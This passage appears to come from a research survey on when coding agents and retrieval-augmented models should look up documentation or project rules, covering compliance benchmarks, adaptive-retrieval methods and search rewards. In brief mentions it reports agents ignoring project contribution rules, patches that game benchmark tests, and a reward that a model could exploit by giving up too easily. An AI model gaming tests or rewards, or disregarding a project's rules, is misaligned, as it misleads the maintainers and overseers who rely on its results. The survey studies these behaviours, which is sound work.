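These labels are guesses made after the fact from the text of the requirement and the grader's reasoning. An agent that noticed a requirement and silently dropped it could leave the same trajectory as one that overlooked it, so the 38.2% does not measure attention. It does suggest that a model may not use a rule even when the rule is in its context.

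Timing seems to matter too. When a task required two things, agents did both 58.1% of the time if the order didn't matter, and did both in the right order 46.7% of the time if the task set one. In SWE-CC, about half of the violations in successful runs occurred while the agent was working, for instance when it committed without running the test suite first. An agent that reads such a rule at the start has to remember it until it commits, perhaps dozens of steps later. Rereading the rule just before committing might work better, but neither benchmark tested this.

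### When nobody points to the guide

Most users don't tell an agent where a project keeps its rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied this situation using open-source projects' rules on AI-generated contributions. Some projects ban these contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave certain steps to a person.

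The benchmark has 106 tasks from 49 projects. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the project, and produces commits and a pull request description. The benchmark excludes rules that the agent couldn't reach from the project's files, so the agent could have learned every rule by reading, though it might have needed more than one file. For example, in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, the instruction file contains a ban and a rule about leaving work to people, while the disclosure and checking rules are in the contribution guide and the pull request template.

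The tests covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Excluding tasks where the harness had already loaded the rule, agents opened the file containing it in 12 of 347 unaided runs, or 3.5%. Of the 248 violations, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened the file. The 3.5% rate is about an eighth of the rate in SWE-CC's link setting. The two studies used different models and rules, but the difference suggests that an instruction makes agents more likely to open the file, even though most ignore it.

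The researchers then either added a sentence to the instruction file reminding agents that AI contributions must follow the project's policy, or quoted the rule itself there. In a separate condition, they let the agent finish, told it which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the submission. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| Type of rule | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
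|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't submit AI contributions | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not estimated | Not estimated | 0–33% |

GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of its unaided runs. Agents rarely opened the rules, so this was almost certainly habit. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in only 4% of its unaided runs. Quoting the rule in text loaded at the start of the run raised that to 8%, but after feedback at the end of the run it ran them every time. Evidently, neither lack of access to the rule nor lack of ability was the obstacle for this model.

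No agent declined a banned contribution without being shown the ban. When the ban was quoted, only one of the four agents, GPT-5.5, refused, and only in 3 of 30 runs. Better retrieval can't resolve the conflict between the user's request for the change and the project's ban on it. The grading was strict, counting a run as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy.

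Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs, and those for leaving a step to a person come from nine or ten. With samples this small, the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. For example, a result of 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as 11.6%.

### Could a careful reader have known?

An agent that breaks a written rule could have looked it up, but it is less clearly at fault for breaking an undocumented constraint. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws this line to check whether benchmark successes are genuine. It counts a requirement if the task states it or if it follows from the task together with the project's documented behaviour. A reference solution often does things that neither the task nor the documented behaviour calls for, and an agent doesn't fail by doing them differently.

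The system applies this standard to each patch that passed a benchmark's tests. One agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the patch may break and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then rejects any test that checks for more than the task requires. The system found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs, or 34.4%. That figure includes violations of explicit requirements and attempts to game the tests, so it doesn't measure how often agents miss unstated rules.

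One task requires an option that writes output to a file the user names. The reference solution also handles file names that contain a colon, but many agents' patches don't, and the task never makes clear whether they should. Yao and colleagues treat this as a defect in the task rather than a failure by the agent. They admit that the line between the two is not always sharp, because an implicit requirement can depend on background knowledge.

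He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, tested requirements that were usually on the far side of that boundary. They took reviewers' requests from real pull requests, moved them into other projects, and planted a bug to go with each. In one example, the bug report says that a function exporting a data table should raise an error for unsupported data types, and the extra requirement is that the error message must name the type. Separate tests check the fix and the requirement. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

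The requirement came from another project's review, so the documentation in the agent's project would generally not contain it. At best, an agent could infer it from the surrounding code, and the researchers kept only requirements that suited that code. They ran four models in the same harness, with and without a written statement of the requirement.

| Model | Bug fixed: without / with | Bug fixed and requirement met: without / with |
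|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 74.9% | 41.3% / 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% / 61.7% | 36.3% / 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% / 66.7% | 38.0% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 9.2% | 3.3% / 4.3% |

When the requirement was not stated, the three stronger models still met it in 51% to 55% of the cases where they fixed the bug, through habit or inference. Stating it raised this to between 64% and 71%. It also seems to have reduced the number of bugs fixed, most clearly for GPT-5.4-mini, whose fix rate fell by 9.9 percentage points. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement made the repair more complicated. Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

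The net effect was positive for every model, but small for all except GPT-5.5. These figures are a rough upper bound on what an agent could gain by finding such a requirement, because here it received a clear, relevant statement without having to search for it. A real search would return longer and less relevant text.

A project's own review discussions are a more realistic source of rules. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract design constraints from these discussions, and people then checked which constraints applied to which task. The result was 1,787 constraints for 495 tasks from six projects.

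One case is a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. Maintainers accepted a fix that called the function distinct(), then reverted it when it mishandled duplicates on the PostgreSQL database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose one other than distinct(). An agent running Gemini 3 Pro used distinct(), and its patch passed every test in the benchmark. The agent couldn't have read the reviewers' discussion, because it took place during the work that finally fixed the bug. It might have found the earlier revert in the project's history, which could have led it to avoid distinct().

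The other constraints divide in the same way. Some come from the review of the change that solved the task, so an agent could not have found them by reading. Others come from reviews of different changes, which an agent could have found only if they were older than the task and it had access to them.

Between a third and a half of the patches met all the constraints that applied to them. Yu and colleagues then showed four agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches that broke at least one constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the revision, GPT-5 passed slightly more tests and the other three agents passed fewer. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote and agreed with human experts 80.8% of the time, so a change of five or six points is modest compared with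 the measurement error. All of the models date from 2025.

### Requirements that only a person can supply

Some benchmarks withhold information that the agent cannot find by searching files. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) starts with well-specified tasks, including some from SWE-bench Pro that top models can usually solve. Human annotators then remove or obscure three to five important pieces of information. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated person, who supplies a missing piece only when asked directly about it, so the agent has to notice each gap first.

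*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more out of the task description. Each of its 480 tasks, which span 12 programming languages, asks an agent to build a whole program from a short, vague request. The requests average 276 tokens, or about 200 words, while the full specifications average 6,764 tokens. The agent may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user answers only from records prepared in advance. The researchers removed the original program and its tests from the agent's environment, so the agent could not have found the answers by reading.

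Six models uncovered between 44.3% and 73.7% of the hidden requirements, and about a fifth to more than a quarter of their questions matched nothing in the records. Models that uncovered more requirements didn't reliably write better programs. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of them and passed 37.2% of the test cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6% and passed 38.2%.

To see how much of the difficulty came from having to ask questions, Peng and colleagues gave the agents every recorded answer at the start of 50 of the smaller tasks. Four of the six models still did worse than they did with the full specification. The agents still had to organise scattered answers and follow them while building the program, much as SWE-CC's agents had to apply a long list of rules after reading it.

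Another experiment on those 50 tasks changed how the agent received examples of the program's inputs and outputs. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the test cases when it had to ask for the examples, and 61.8% when they were already in its working directory as files. It uncovered slightly fewer hidden requirements in the second case, so better questions don't explain the gain. With the files, the agent didn't have to ask for examples and could also run its program against them. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but being able to check the program is a plausible reason why the gain was so much larger than the gains from supplying rules as prose.

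## What has question answering taught about retrieving only when needed?

Researchers first developed adaptive retrieval on factual questions. Because each question has a known answer, they can ask a model the same question with and without a search and see whether the search made a difference. This comparison is much harder with a change to a software project. In these experiments, retrieval usually means adding passages from Wikipedia to the model's context.

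### Signals that trigger a search

Four influential methods from 2022 to 2024 were tested on models that are now obsolete, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Later work still uses the same signals, though.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, decided when to retrieve based on how well known the subject of a question is. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a database of facts, and measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Models did much better on popular subjects, and larger models improved mostly on those. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. The method therefore searches when a subject's popularity is below a threshold and otherwise relies on the model's stored knowledge. They set a separate threshold for each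 type of question, such as who directed a film, to maximise accuracy on a development set. The right threshold also depends on the model. With one search method, GPT-3 searched on 40% of the questions, while small models searched on nearly all of them.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that uses the probability a model assigns to each word to decide when to search. The model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If every word is above a probability threshold, the sentence stands. Otherwise, FLARE runs a search, discards the draft and has the model write the sentence again with the results in its context. The search query is either the draft without the low-probability words or a question about them. In one example, the draft says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University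 of Delaware. Searching with the wrong university could return misleading pages, so FLARE leaves the name out of the query.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to request searches itself. They had GPT-4 judge, for thousands of examples, whether outside documents would improve the response. A smaller model learned to imitate these judgments and labeled 150,000 training examples. The final model, built on Llama 2, learned from those examples to produce a special token when a search would help. It searches if the probability of that token is above a threshold, which a developer can change without retraining. One weakness is that the labels reflect GPT-4's judgment of each request, not whether Llama 2 could answer it without documents. A model can learn from them which kinds of request usually need documents, but not which ones it would get wrong without them.

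In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small separate classifier to read a question and choose no search, one search or several rounds of search. They tried all three options on each training question and labeled it with the simplest one that gave the right answer. When all three failed, they labeled the question by its dataset, with one search for datasets of simple questions and several rounds for datasets whose questions combine facts from several documents.

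| Method | Signal | Test | Accuracy when always searching | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity threshold | Page views of the subject | GPT-3, the 14,000 Wikidata questions | 41% | 46.5% |
| FLARE | Word probabilities in a draft sentence | GPT-3.5, questions that combine two facts | 39.4% (one search), 39.0% (one per sentence) | 51.0% |
| Self-RAG | Probability of a learned token | Llama 2 7B, questions about rare subjects | 48.7% | 54.9% |
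| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier's label for the question | GPT-3.5, six datasets | 45.3% (one search), 49.7% (several rounds) | 49.0% |

Not all of these gains come from good timing, because most of the methods change something else as well. The 46.5% for the popularity threshold comes from a version in which the model writes its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. FLARE's advantage comes mostly from better queries. Accuracy was already 48.8% when the researchers searched before every sentence and used the model's draft as the query. Self-RAG compares several passages and keeps the best-supported continuation, and it uses a low threshold to encourage frequent searching. Adaptive-RAG did slightly worse than always using several rounds, but it averaged 1.03 rounds per question instead of 2.81.

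The more robust benefits are fewer searches and fewer answers spoiled by irrelevant text. On a set of yes/no questions that need general knowledge, such as "Would a pear sink in water?", GPT-3.5 got 72.9% right without searching and 68.6% with one search. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its accuracy fell once it searched for more than half of the sentences. Asai and colleagues found that adding retrieval raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 29.3% to 50.8% on questions about rare subjects, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on trivia questions, many of which the model could already answer.

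Poor decisions about when to search also hurt Adaptive-RAG, whose classifier sent about 69% of the questions that needed no search to a search anyway. With perfect labels, the same system would have reached 58.6% accuracy with half a round of search per question. A better classifier could close only part of that gap, because the perfect labels come from checking which option gave the right answer, which is partly luck.

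### Do simple estimates work as well?

Later methods were more complex, with some comparing a model's answers in two languages or inspecting its internal states. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested whether the added complexity was worthwhile by comparing eight published pipelines, including FLARE and Adaptive-RAG, with 27 general-purpose estimates of a model's uncertainty. One estimate, mean entropy, averages how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Another samples several answers to the same question and measures how similar they are. A small classifier then uses the estimate to decide whether to search.

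All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B and answered 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

| Dataset | Never searching | Always searching once | Best simple estimate | Best pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 29.8% (2.14) |
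| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 14.0% (3.63) |

On the first three datasets, where one document usually contains the answer, the simple estimates matched or beat the pipelines. They also called the language model at most about twice per question, while some pipelines called it about 30 times or more. On the other three datasets, whose questions combine facts from several documents, the best pipeline was 2.4 to 7.2 points better. But it searched about three times per question, while the simple estimates only chose between searching once and not searching. The comparison slightly overstates the performance of both approaches, because it uses the best method for each dataset, which is known only after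 the test.

The simple estimates skipped most searches only on TriviaQA, where the model already knew most of the answers, and there they beat searching every time by about 5 points. On four of the other datasets, they searched on nearly every question and gained a point or less. This fits the formula for the value of reading, which predicts little gain from skipping searches when *p*, the chance of being right without them, is low.

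The study also measured how well each method identified the questions that the model could answer without retrieval. Given one question that the model gets right unaided and one that it gets wrong, mean entropy is higher for the wrong one 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset. The pipeline DRAGIN had some of the best accuracy, but its figures were 46% to 58%, close to guessing. A system can evidently answer well by searching often and reading the results well, even if it is poor at detecting which questions the model can answer unaided. The figures for mean entropy are higher than the 53% to 64% that Kaddour and colleagues found when coding agents predicted their own success, although the models and the kinds of estimate differ.

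A rule tuned on one kind of question does not fully carry over to another. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and used them on a different one, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the methods searched more often and became worse at telling what the model knew. A threshold tuned on trivia would probably need retuning for code.

### What a reward teaches about searching

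Since 2025, much of the research has moved from hand-designed signals to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about searching therefore depends on what the reward measures.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using a simple reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue. The instructions allow any number of searches. The researchers left the inserted passages out of the training signal so that the model learned only from text it had written. Compared with a range of existing retrieval methods, average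 accuracy was 41% higher in relative terms for the larger model and 20% higher for the smaller one.

This reward teaches a model how to search but gives it no reason to stop. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50 of training, almost every attempt included a search. Later on, about half of the searches came after the agent had found enough evidence. The reward sets *c*, the cost of reading in the formula, to zero, so searching is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of a right answer at all. When the model can answer a question with or without searching, both kinds of attempt score 1, so training doesn't favour the one without a search.

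The obvious remedy is to penalize searches. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and loses 0.1 for each search. If it is right 60% of the time from memory and 65% of the time after one search, searching lowers its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.55. If it is right 10% of the time from memory and 70% after one search, searching raises its expected reward from 0.10 to 0.60. A model that knew these chances would therefore search exactly when doing so raised its chance of a right answer by more than the penalty.

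In practice, a fixed penalty for searching worked badly. When Tang and colleagues added one, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy was lower than with the simple reward, and training collapsed around step 250. A likely reason is that a wrong answer is penalized only if the model searched. On hard questions, a model that is still bad at searching does best by guessing, so it never gets the practice that would make searching worthwhile. The share of questions the model could answer without a search also rose during training, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a rule about which questions need a search goes out of date.

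IKEA, a search agent from 2025, has a reward that treats wrong answers differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the part that depends on searching, where *n* is the number of searches and *N* is the maximum allowed:

- for a right answer, *r*₊(1 − *n*/*N*)
- for a wrong answer without a search, 0
- for a wrong answer after a search, *r*₋

A right answer from memory earns the full bonus *r*₊, and each search reduces it. If a developer sets *r*₋ slightly above zero, a failed search scores better than a failed guess, which removes the incentive to guess on hard questions. The method also trains the model on a balanced mix of questions it can and can't answer from memory, according to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). The same survey describes Frugal-RAG, which trains an explicit stop action. *R1-Searcher++*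 (2025) adds a reward for using fewer searches and also trains the model to memorise what it retrieves, so that it has less to look up later.

Tang and colleagues' method measures whether a question needs a search by having the model attempt it several times without search and several times with it. If at least two attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and the method penalises every search. If none of them is right but an attempt with search is, the question needs a search, and the method penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. In all other cases it applies no penalty. It applies penalties only to fully correct answers, and only after an earlier stage in which the model has learned to use search freely.

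The table compares the result with three earlier methods on seven datasets, all with Qwen2.5 7B. StepSearch and HiPRAG also reward individual search steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although it could answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

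SAAS was about one point less accurate than HiPRAG on average and made fewer than half as many searches. The gap was larger on Natural Questions, where SAAS got 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. Even after this training, the model still searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory. Two simpler versions of the training were less accurate with the 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start of training, and to 42.8% when the researchers judged each question only once, before training.

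How much searching is too much depends on the application. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as using resources out of proportion to the gain in correct answers, so a model can be over-searching even while its accuracy rises. A casual chat can stop early, while legal research may need to be exhaustive. In the formula, the ratio of *L*, the harm from a mistake, to *c* represents this difference. Training with a single penalty per search fixes that ratio in advance, so a model trained on trivia questions, where mistakes do little harm, may search too little where mistakes are more serious.

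### Being unsure is different from needing a search

Most of the signals above measure whether the model is likely to be wrong, but an agent deciding whether to search needs to know whether searching would make it right. The model's confidence isn't enough to decide this, because searching can't resolve every uncertainty and would correct some answers the model is confident in.

Mallen and colleagues provide a good example. They sorted their questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without a retrieved passage:

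| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly without the passage, so *p* = 0.34. In every hundred questions, the passage corrected 17 of the 66 wrong answers, so *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error, was about 0.26. It also made 10 of the 34 right answers wrong, so *h*, the chance that reading spoils a right answer, was about 0.29. Always searching therefore raised accuracy by 7 points.

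If the model could perfectly predict when its own answer was wrong, and searched only then, it would search on 66% of the questions and get 51% of all the questions right. About three quarters of those searches would still leave the answer wrong. If it could instead predict when a search would help, it would reach the same 51% by searching on only 17% of the questions.

In the largest group, where GPT-3 was wrong with or without retrieval, the retrieved passage contained the answer only 11% of the time. Searching the same way again would probably not have helped much. It would be better to try another source or a different query, or to have the model admit it doesn't know. *BAPO* (2026) trains models to admit this by rewarding "I don't know" when none of the model's attempts at a question, with search available, is right. A model could exploit this reward by giving up too easily, so the method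 switches the reward off if the model says "I don't know" too often early in training.

The benefit of searching is also easy to mismeasure. Comparing runs where an agent retrieved something with runs where it didn't has the same weakness as the trajectory studies, since differences in task difficulty can make retrieval look useful even when it does harm. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews a study of skills in which this happened. Agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't, but when the researchers reran the tasks where agents had retrieved a skill with skills disabled, the agents did better. Zhang adds that even this comparison is flawed, because whether an agent retrieves in a given run can depend on the same chance events that decide whether it succeeds. Running every task several times with retrieval available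 and several times without it, then comparing the averages over all runs, gives a cleaner estimate.

### What changes when the task is code

Popularity is a less reliable signal for code. Models probably remember popular libraries best, but in the versions that were common when their training data was collected. Next.js is among the most widely used web frameworks, yet the agents Vercel tested still wrote outdated code for it. With a popularity threshold, those agents would have relied on memory. FLARE's signal could fail in the same way, because a model may well assign the highest probability to a function's old name. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, lists training on outdated public code among the main obstacles for coding models. Projects usually record the installed version, however, so a harness could compare it with the model's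 training date instead of relying on the model's uncertainty. Some researchers have adapted the older signals to code, for instance by fetching documentation only for rarely used functions, or by training a completion model, Repoformer, to judge whether retrieval would help.

Many other answers are specific to one project, and a wrong guess may still run and pass the tests. Suppose a developer used Tang and colleagues' method on coding tasks and counted an attempt as right when it passed the tests. The Jinja patch without a changelog entry would count as a success without any reading, so training would treat the contribution guide as unnecessary and penalise the agent for opening it. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often, since having the project rules in a file improved agents' compliance but not their resolve rate. To train an agent to read the rules, the reward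 would have to depend on following them as well as on passing the tests.

Coding agents also take actions that can't always be undone. FLARE can discard a draft sentence without harm, and an agent can discard a draft edit, but it can't take back a command that has deleted a database. The rewards in this section treat every wrong answer as equally bad, so they would not teach a model to be more careful before an irreversible step. An agent's edits also change the project, and Tao and colleagues point out that intermediate changes can influence later decisions. A classifier that reads the task once at the start, as in Adaptive-RAG, would therefore miss needs for documentation that arise partway through.

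A coding agent, however, can check many guesses by running them. Calling a function that no longer exists usually produces an error within seconds, so trying the call may take less effort than reading the manual first. Reading first is most useful when running the code would not reveal a problem, as with a project's commit rules or a deprecated function that still works, or when running the code is dangerous.

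## Can coding models be trained to decide when to look something up?

Researchers have trained language models to decide when to look something up in several narrow settings: code completion, household tasks in a text simulator, function calling, logic puzzles and medical calculations. The clearest benefit is that the models look things up less often without doing worse. Gains in accuracy are smaller or harder to attribute to better decisions. None of these methods trains a full coding agent to decide when to open a document in a real project, so they are only indirectly relevant to that problem.

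### Early systems for writing and completing code

The first attempts date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but later methods reuse their ideas. *ToolCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) taught small models to search for library functions while writing code. The starting model, CodeGen-2B, has 2 billion parameters. It chose a wrong or non-existent function in more than 26% of cases with the popular libraries NumPy and Pandas, and in more than 90% with private libraries it had never seen.

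The researchers took about 60,000 Python functions from public projects and asked ChatGPT to insert a search before important library calls. Each search had a query describing what the library function should do, followed by the function's name as the answer. They discarded a sample if ChatGPT had altered the original code or if the code after a search didn't use the function in the answer, which left 53,000 samples with an average of 3.2 searches each. After training on these, the model writes code normally until it produces a marker that opens a search. Once it finishes the query, the software pauses it, runs the search, inserts the top result and lets it continue.

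This training raised the share of a set of NumPy problems that CodeGen-2B solved on the first attempt from 29.1% to 41.6%. Little of the gain came from searching. A smaller version of the model solved 18.5% of the NumPy problems before training and 35.6% after it, and it still solved 33.8% with the search switched off, when it had to supply the answer to its own query. Stating what a function should do before choosing one may help a model. The search mattered more for TorchData, a library too new for the models to have seen, where it accounted for 4.3 of the 4.8 points that CodeGen-2B gained.

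ToolCoder could learn where to search from its training data, but had little chance to learn when not to. Every sample contained at least one search, and ChatGPT chose the positions without information about which functions the smaller model could already use correctly. Self-RAG's labels came from GPT-4, which also lacked information about what the smaller model could do without retrieval.

In *REPOFORMER*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) solved this by labelling each example according to how retrieval affected the model's performance. The model had to fill in missing lines of code and could retrieve similar code from other files in the project. Retrieval usually made no difference. On one set of 455 functions, adding retrieved code to StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model, turned 53 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, and left the other 386 results unchanged.

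To build the training data, the researchers removed pieces of code from 18,000 Python projects and had a 1-billion-parameter model fill each gap twice, once with retrieved code and once without. They labeled the gap "retrieve" if the version with retrieved code was closer to the original text, and "don't retrieve" otherwise. They then trained models jointly to predict this label after reading the current file and to write the missing code. At run time, the model reads the file once and gives a probability for the "retrieve" token. If the probability is above a threshold, the software fetches code from other files. If not, the model goes straight on to the completion, so the decision adds almost no computation.

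The two training goals needed separate weights. When the researchers merged them into a single measure of error, the many words of code outweighed the one-word decision about retrieval, and the model triggered retrieval almost every time.

Repoformer beat ordinary models of the same size that always retrieved. With 1 billion parameters, it passed the tests on 28.8% of the functions, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model with constant retrieval and 22.2% without any. But Repoformer had also learned to make better use of retrieved code. Comparing it with itself shows what the decisions added:

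| Repoformer, 1 billion parameters | API completion: share retrieved | API completion: similarity to the original | API completion: time saved | Line completion: share retrieved | Line completion: similarity to the original | Line completion: time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieves | 100% | 72.0 | 0% | 100% | 75.9 | 0% |
| Retrieves above a low threshold | 61% | 72.7 | 28% | 62% | 76.0 | 27% |
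| Retrieves only if "retrieve" is the likeliest next token | 18% | 71.0 | 69% | 19% | 74.5 | 61% |

Better decisions therefore raised accuracy by less than a point, and their main benefit was speed. When Repoformer chose not to retrieve, it was right about 80% of the time, meaning that its completion was already correct or that retrieval wouldn't have improved it. For the ordinary models, never retrieving would have been right about as often or more, because retrieval had helped on only about 20% of their completions or fewer. Repoformer may gain from retrieval more often than they do, so the right baseline is unclear.

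The 1-billion-parameter Repoformer can also decide when much larger models should retrieve. When it did this for ChatGPT, API completions took 28% less time than when retrieving every time and were slightly more accurate. Repoformer has no information about what ChatGPT has memorised, so it had probably learned to recognise which gaps in the code depend on other files. A coding agent could use the same kind of judgement, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

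Documentation raises the same issue as retrieved code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that documentation helped models call rarely used functions but made them worse at calling common ones, so the researchers fetched it selectively. In the formula for the value of reading, *p*, the chance of being right without the documentation, is low for rare functions and high for common ones.

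### Can search results show that there is nothing to find?

A simpler approach, which needs no training, is to run the search and ignore the results if their scores are low. Wu and colleagues tried this for code completion, along with a rule that drafts a completion first and searches only if the model is uncertain. For line and API completion, both rules maintained accuracy with half the retrievals. They did not work well on every task, and both add delay because the system has to search or generate before it can decide.

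Low scores are a much poorer guide in the searches that coding agents do. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) collected 345 searches for which a project contained at least one relevant file. They also collected 50 real bug reports for which a search should return nothing, because the cause lay outside the project, such as in another library, an external service or a mistake by the user. They tested three search methods, each of which returned nothing when its best score fell below a threshold set on other projects. A search succeeded if it returned a relevant file among its top 20 results, or returned nothing when the project had no relevant file.

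| Search method | Success when always returning files | Success with the threshold | Correctly returned nothing | Answerable searches that passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words, paths and names | 49.9% | 29.4% | 58.0% | 42.3% |
| BM25, a standard keyword ranking | 46.3% | 22.0% | 98.0% | 18.8% |
| Jina, which compares meanings | 48.9% | 33.4% | 94.0% | 37.7% |

The threshold made all three methods worse because it rejected most of the answerable searches. This was partly because Qin and Xie chose the thresholds by giving the 50 unanswerable searches the same total weight as the 345 answerable ones, which favours rejecting too much. A threshold chosen for overall success would probably have rejected far fewer. But the scores also gave little information about which searches were answerable, and the first method's scores were no better than chance.

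Qin and Xie also paired 32 bug reports with the wrong project, which made them easier to reject. With these included, the threshold seemed to help the first method, raising its success from 46.1% to 49.6%, because it rejected all 32. It rejected only 34% of the 50 realistic cases. A coding agent will rarely search the wrong project, so a developer testing a rule for when to give up should use plausible requests.

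### Learning from both branches of a decision

An agent faces the same decision whenever it has a skill available. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first compared 513 runs with access to skills against runs on the same tasks without them. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of cases, made it worse in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. The descriptions of the harmful skills matched the task about as closely as those of the helpful ones, so an agent can't tell them apart by how relevant they look.

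Their training method, SelSkill, compares the two choices directly:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the software records how uncertain the model is about its next words. Places where it is very uncertain become candidates for a comparison.
2. At a chosen place, the software continues the run twice from the same history. In one continuation it forces the agent to open a particular skill, and in the other it forces the agent to skip it. Both continue to the end of the task.
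3. If only one continuation succeeds, the method prefers that one. If both succeed, it prefers the one with fewer steps. If both fail, it discards the pair.
4. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely and the other one less likely, using a technique called direct preference optimisation. It counts only the model's next three replies after the choice, which keeps the training close to the decision.

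The researchers mixed these with pairs of complete runs of the same task, one successful and one failed. They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulator in which an agent does household jobs such as heating food, and on BFCL, a benchmark for calling functions over several turns.

| Test and model | No skills | Skills, before SelSkill | Skills, after SelSkill | Skills opened per task, before and after |
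|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 4B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 0.58 and 0.59 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B | 78.9% | 75.8% | 86.7% | 2.55 and 0.44 |
| BFCL, Qwen3 14B | 14.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% | 0.73 and 1.01 |

Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with skills than without them. Afterward, it opened far fewer skills and did much better. On BFCL, however, the trained model opened more skills than before, so the method does not simply teach agents to avoid them.

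Some of the improvement is unrelated to choosing skills. On BFCL, success in runs that opened no skill rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. That group may have included different tasks after training, but training on pairs of complete runs probably also made the model better at the tasks themselves. A model trained on similar pairs without any skills would have been a fairer baseline than the untrained one.

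The comparisons at individual decisions seem to matter, though. On ALFWorld, one round of training on complete runs alone left the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate at 75.0%, about where it started. Training only on comparisons at skill calls raised it to 80.5%, but the model then opened 4.29 skills per task and more than half of its calls failed. Training on a mixture of the two reached 82.8% with 0.66 skills per task. Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole task. Success improved, but the model's use of skills remained unstable, presumably because a reward at the end of a long run gives little information about any one choice.

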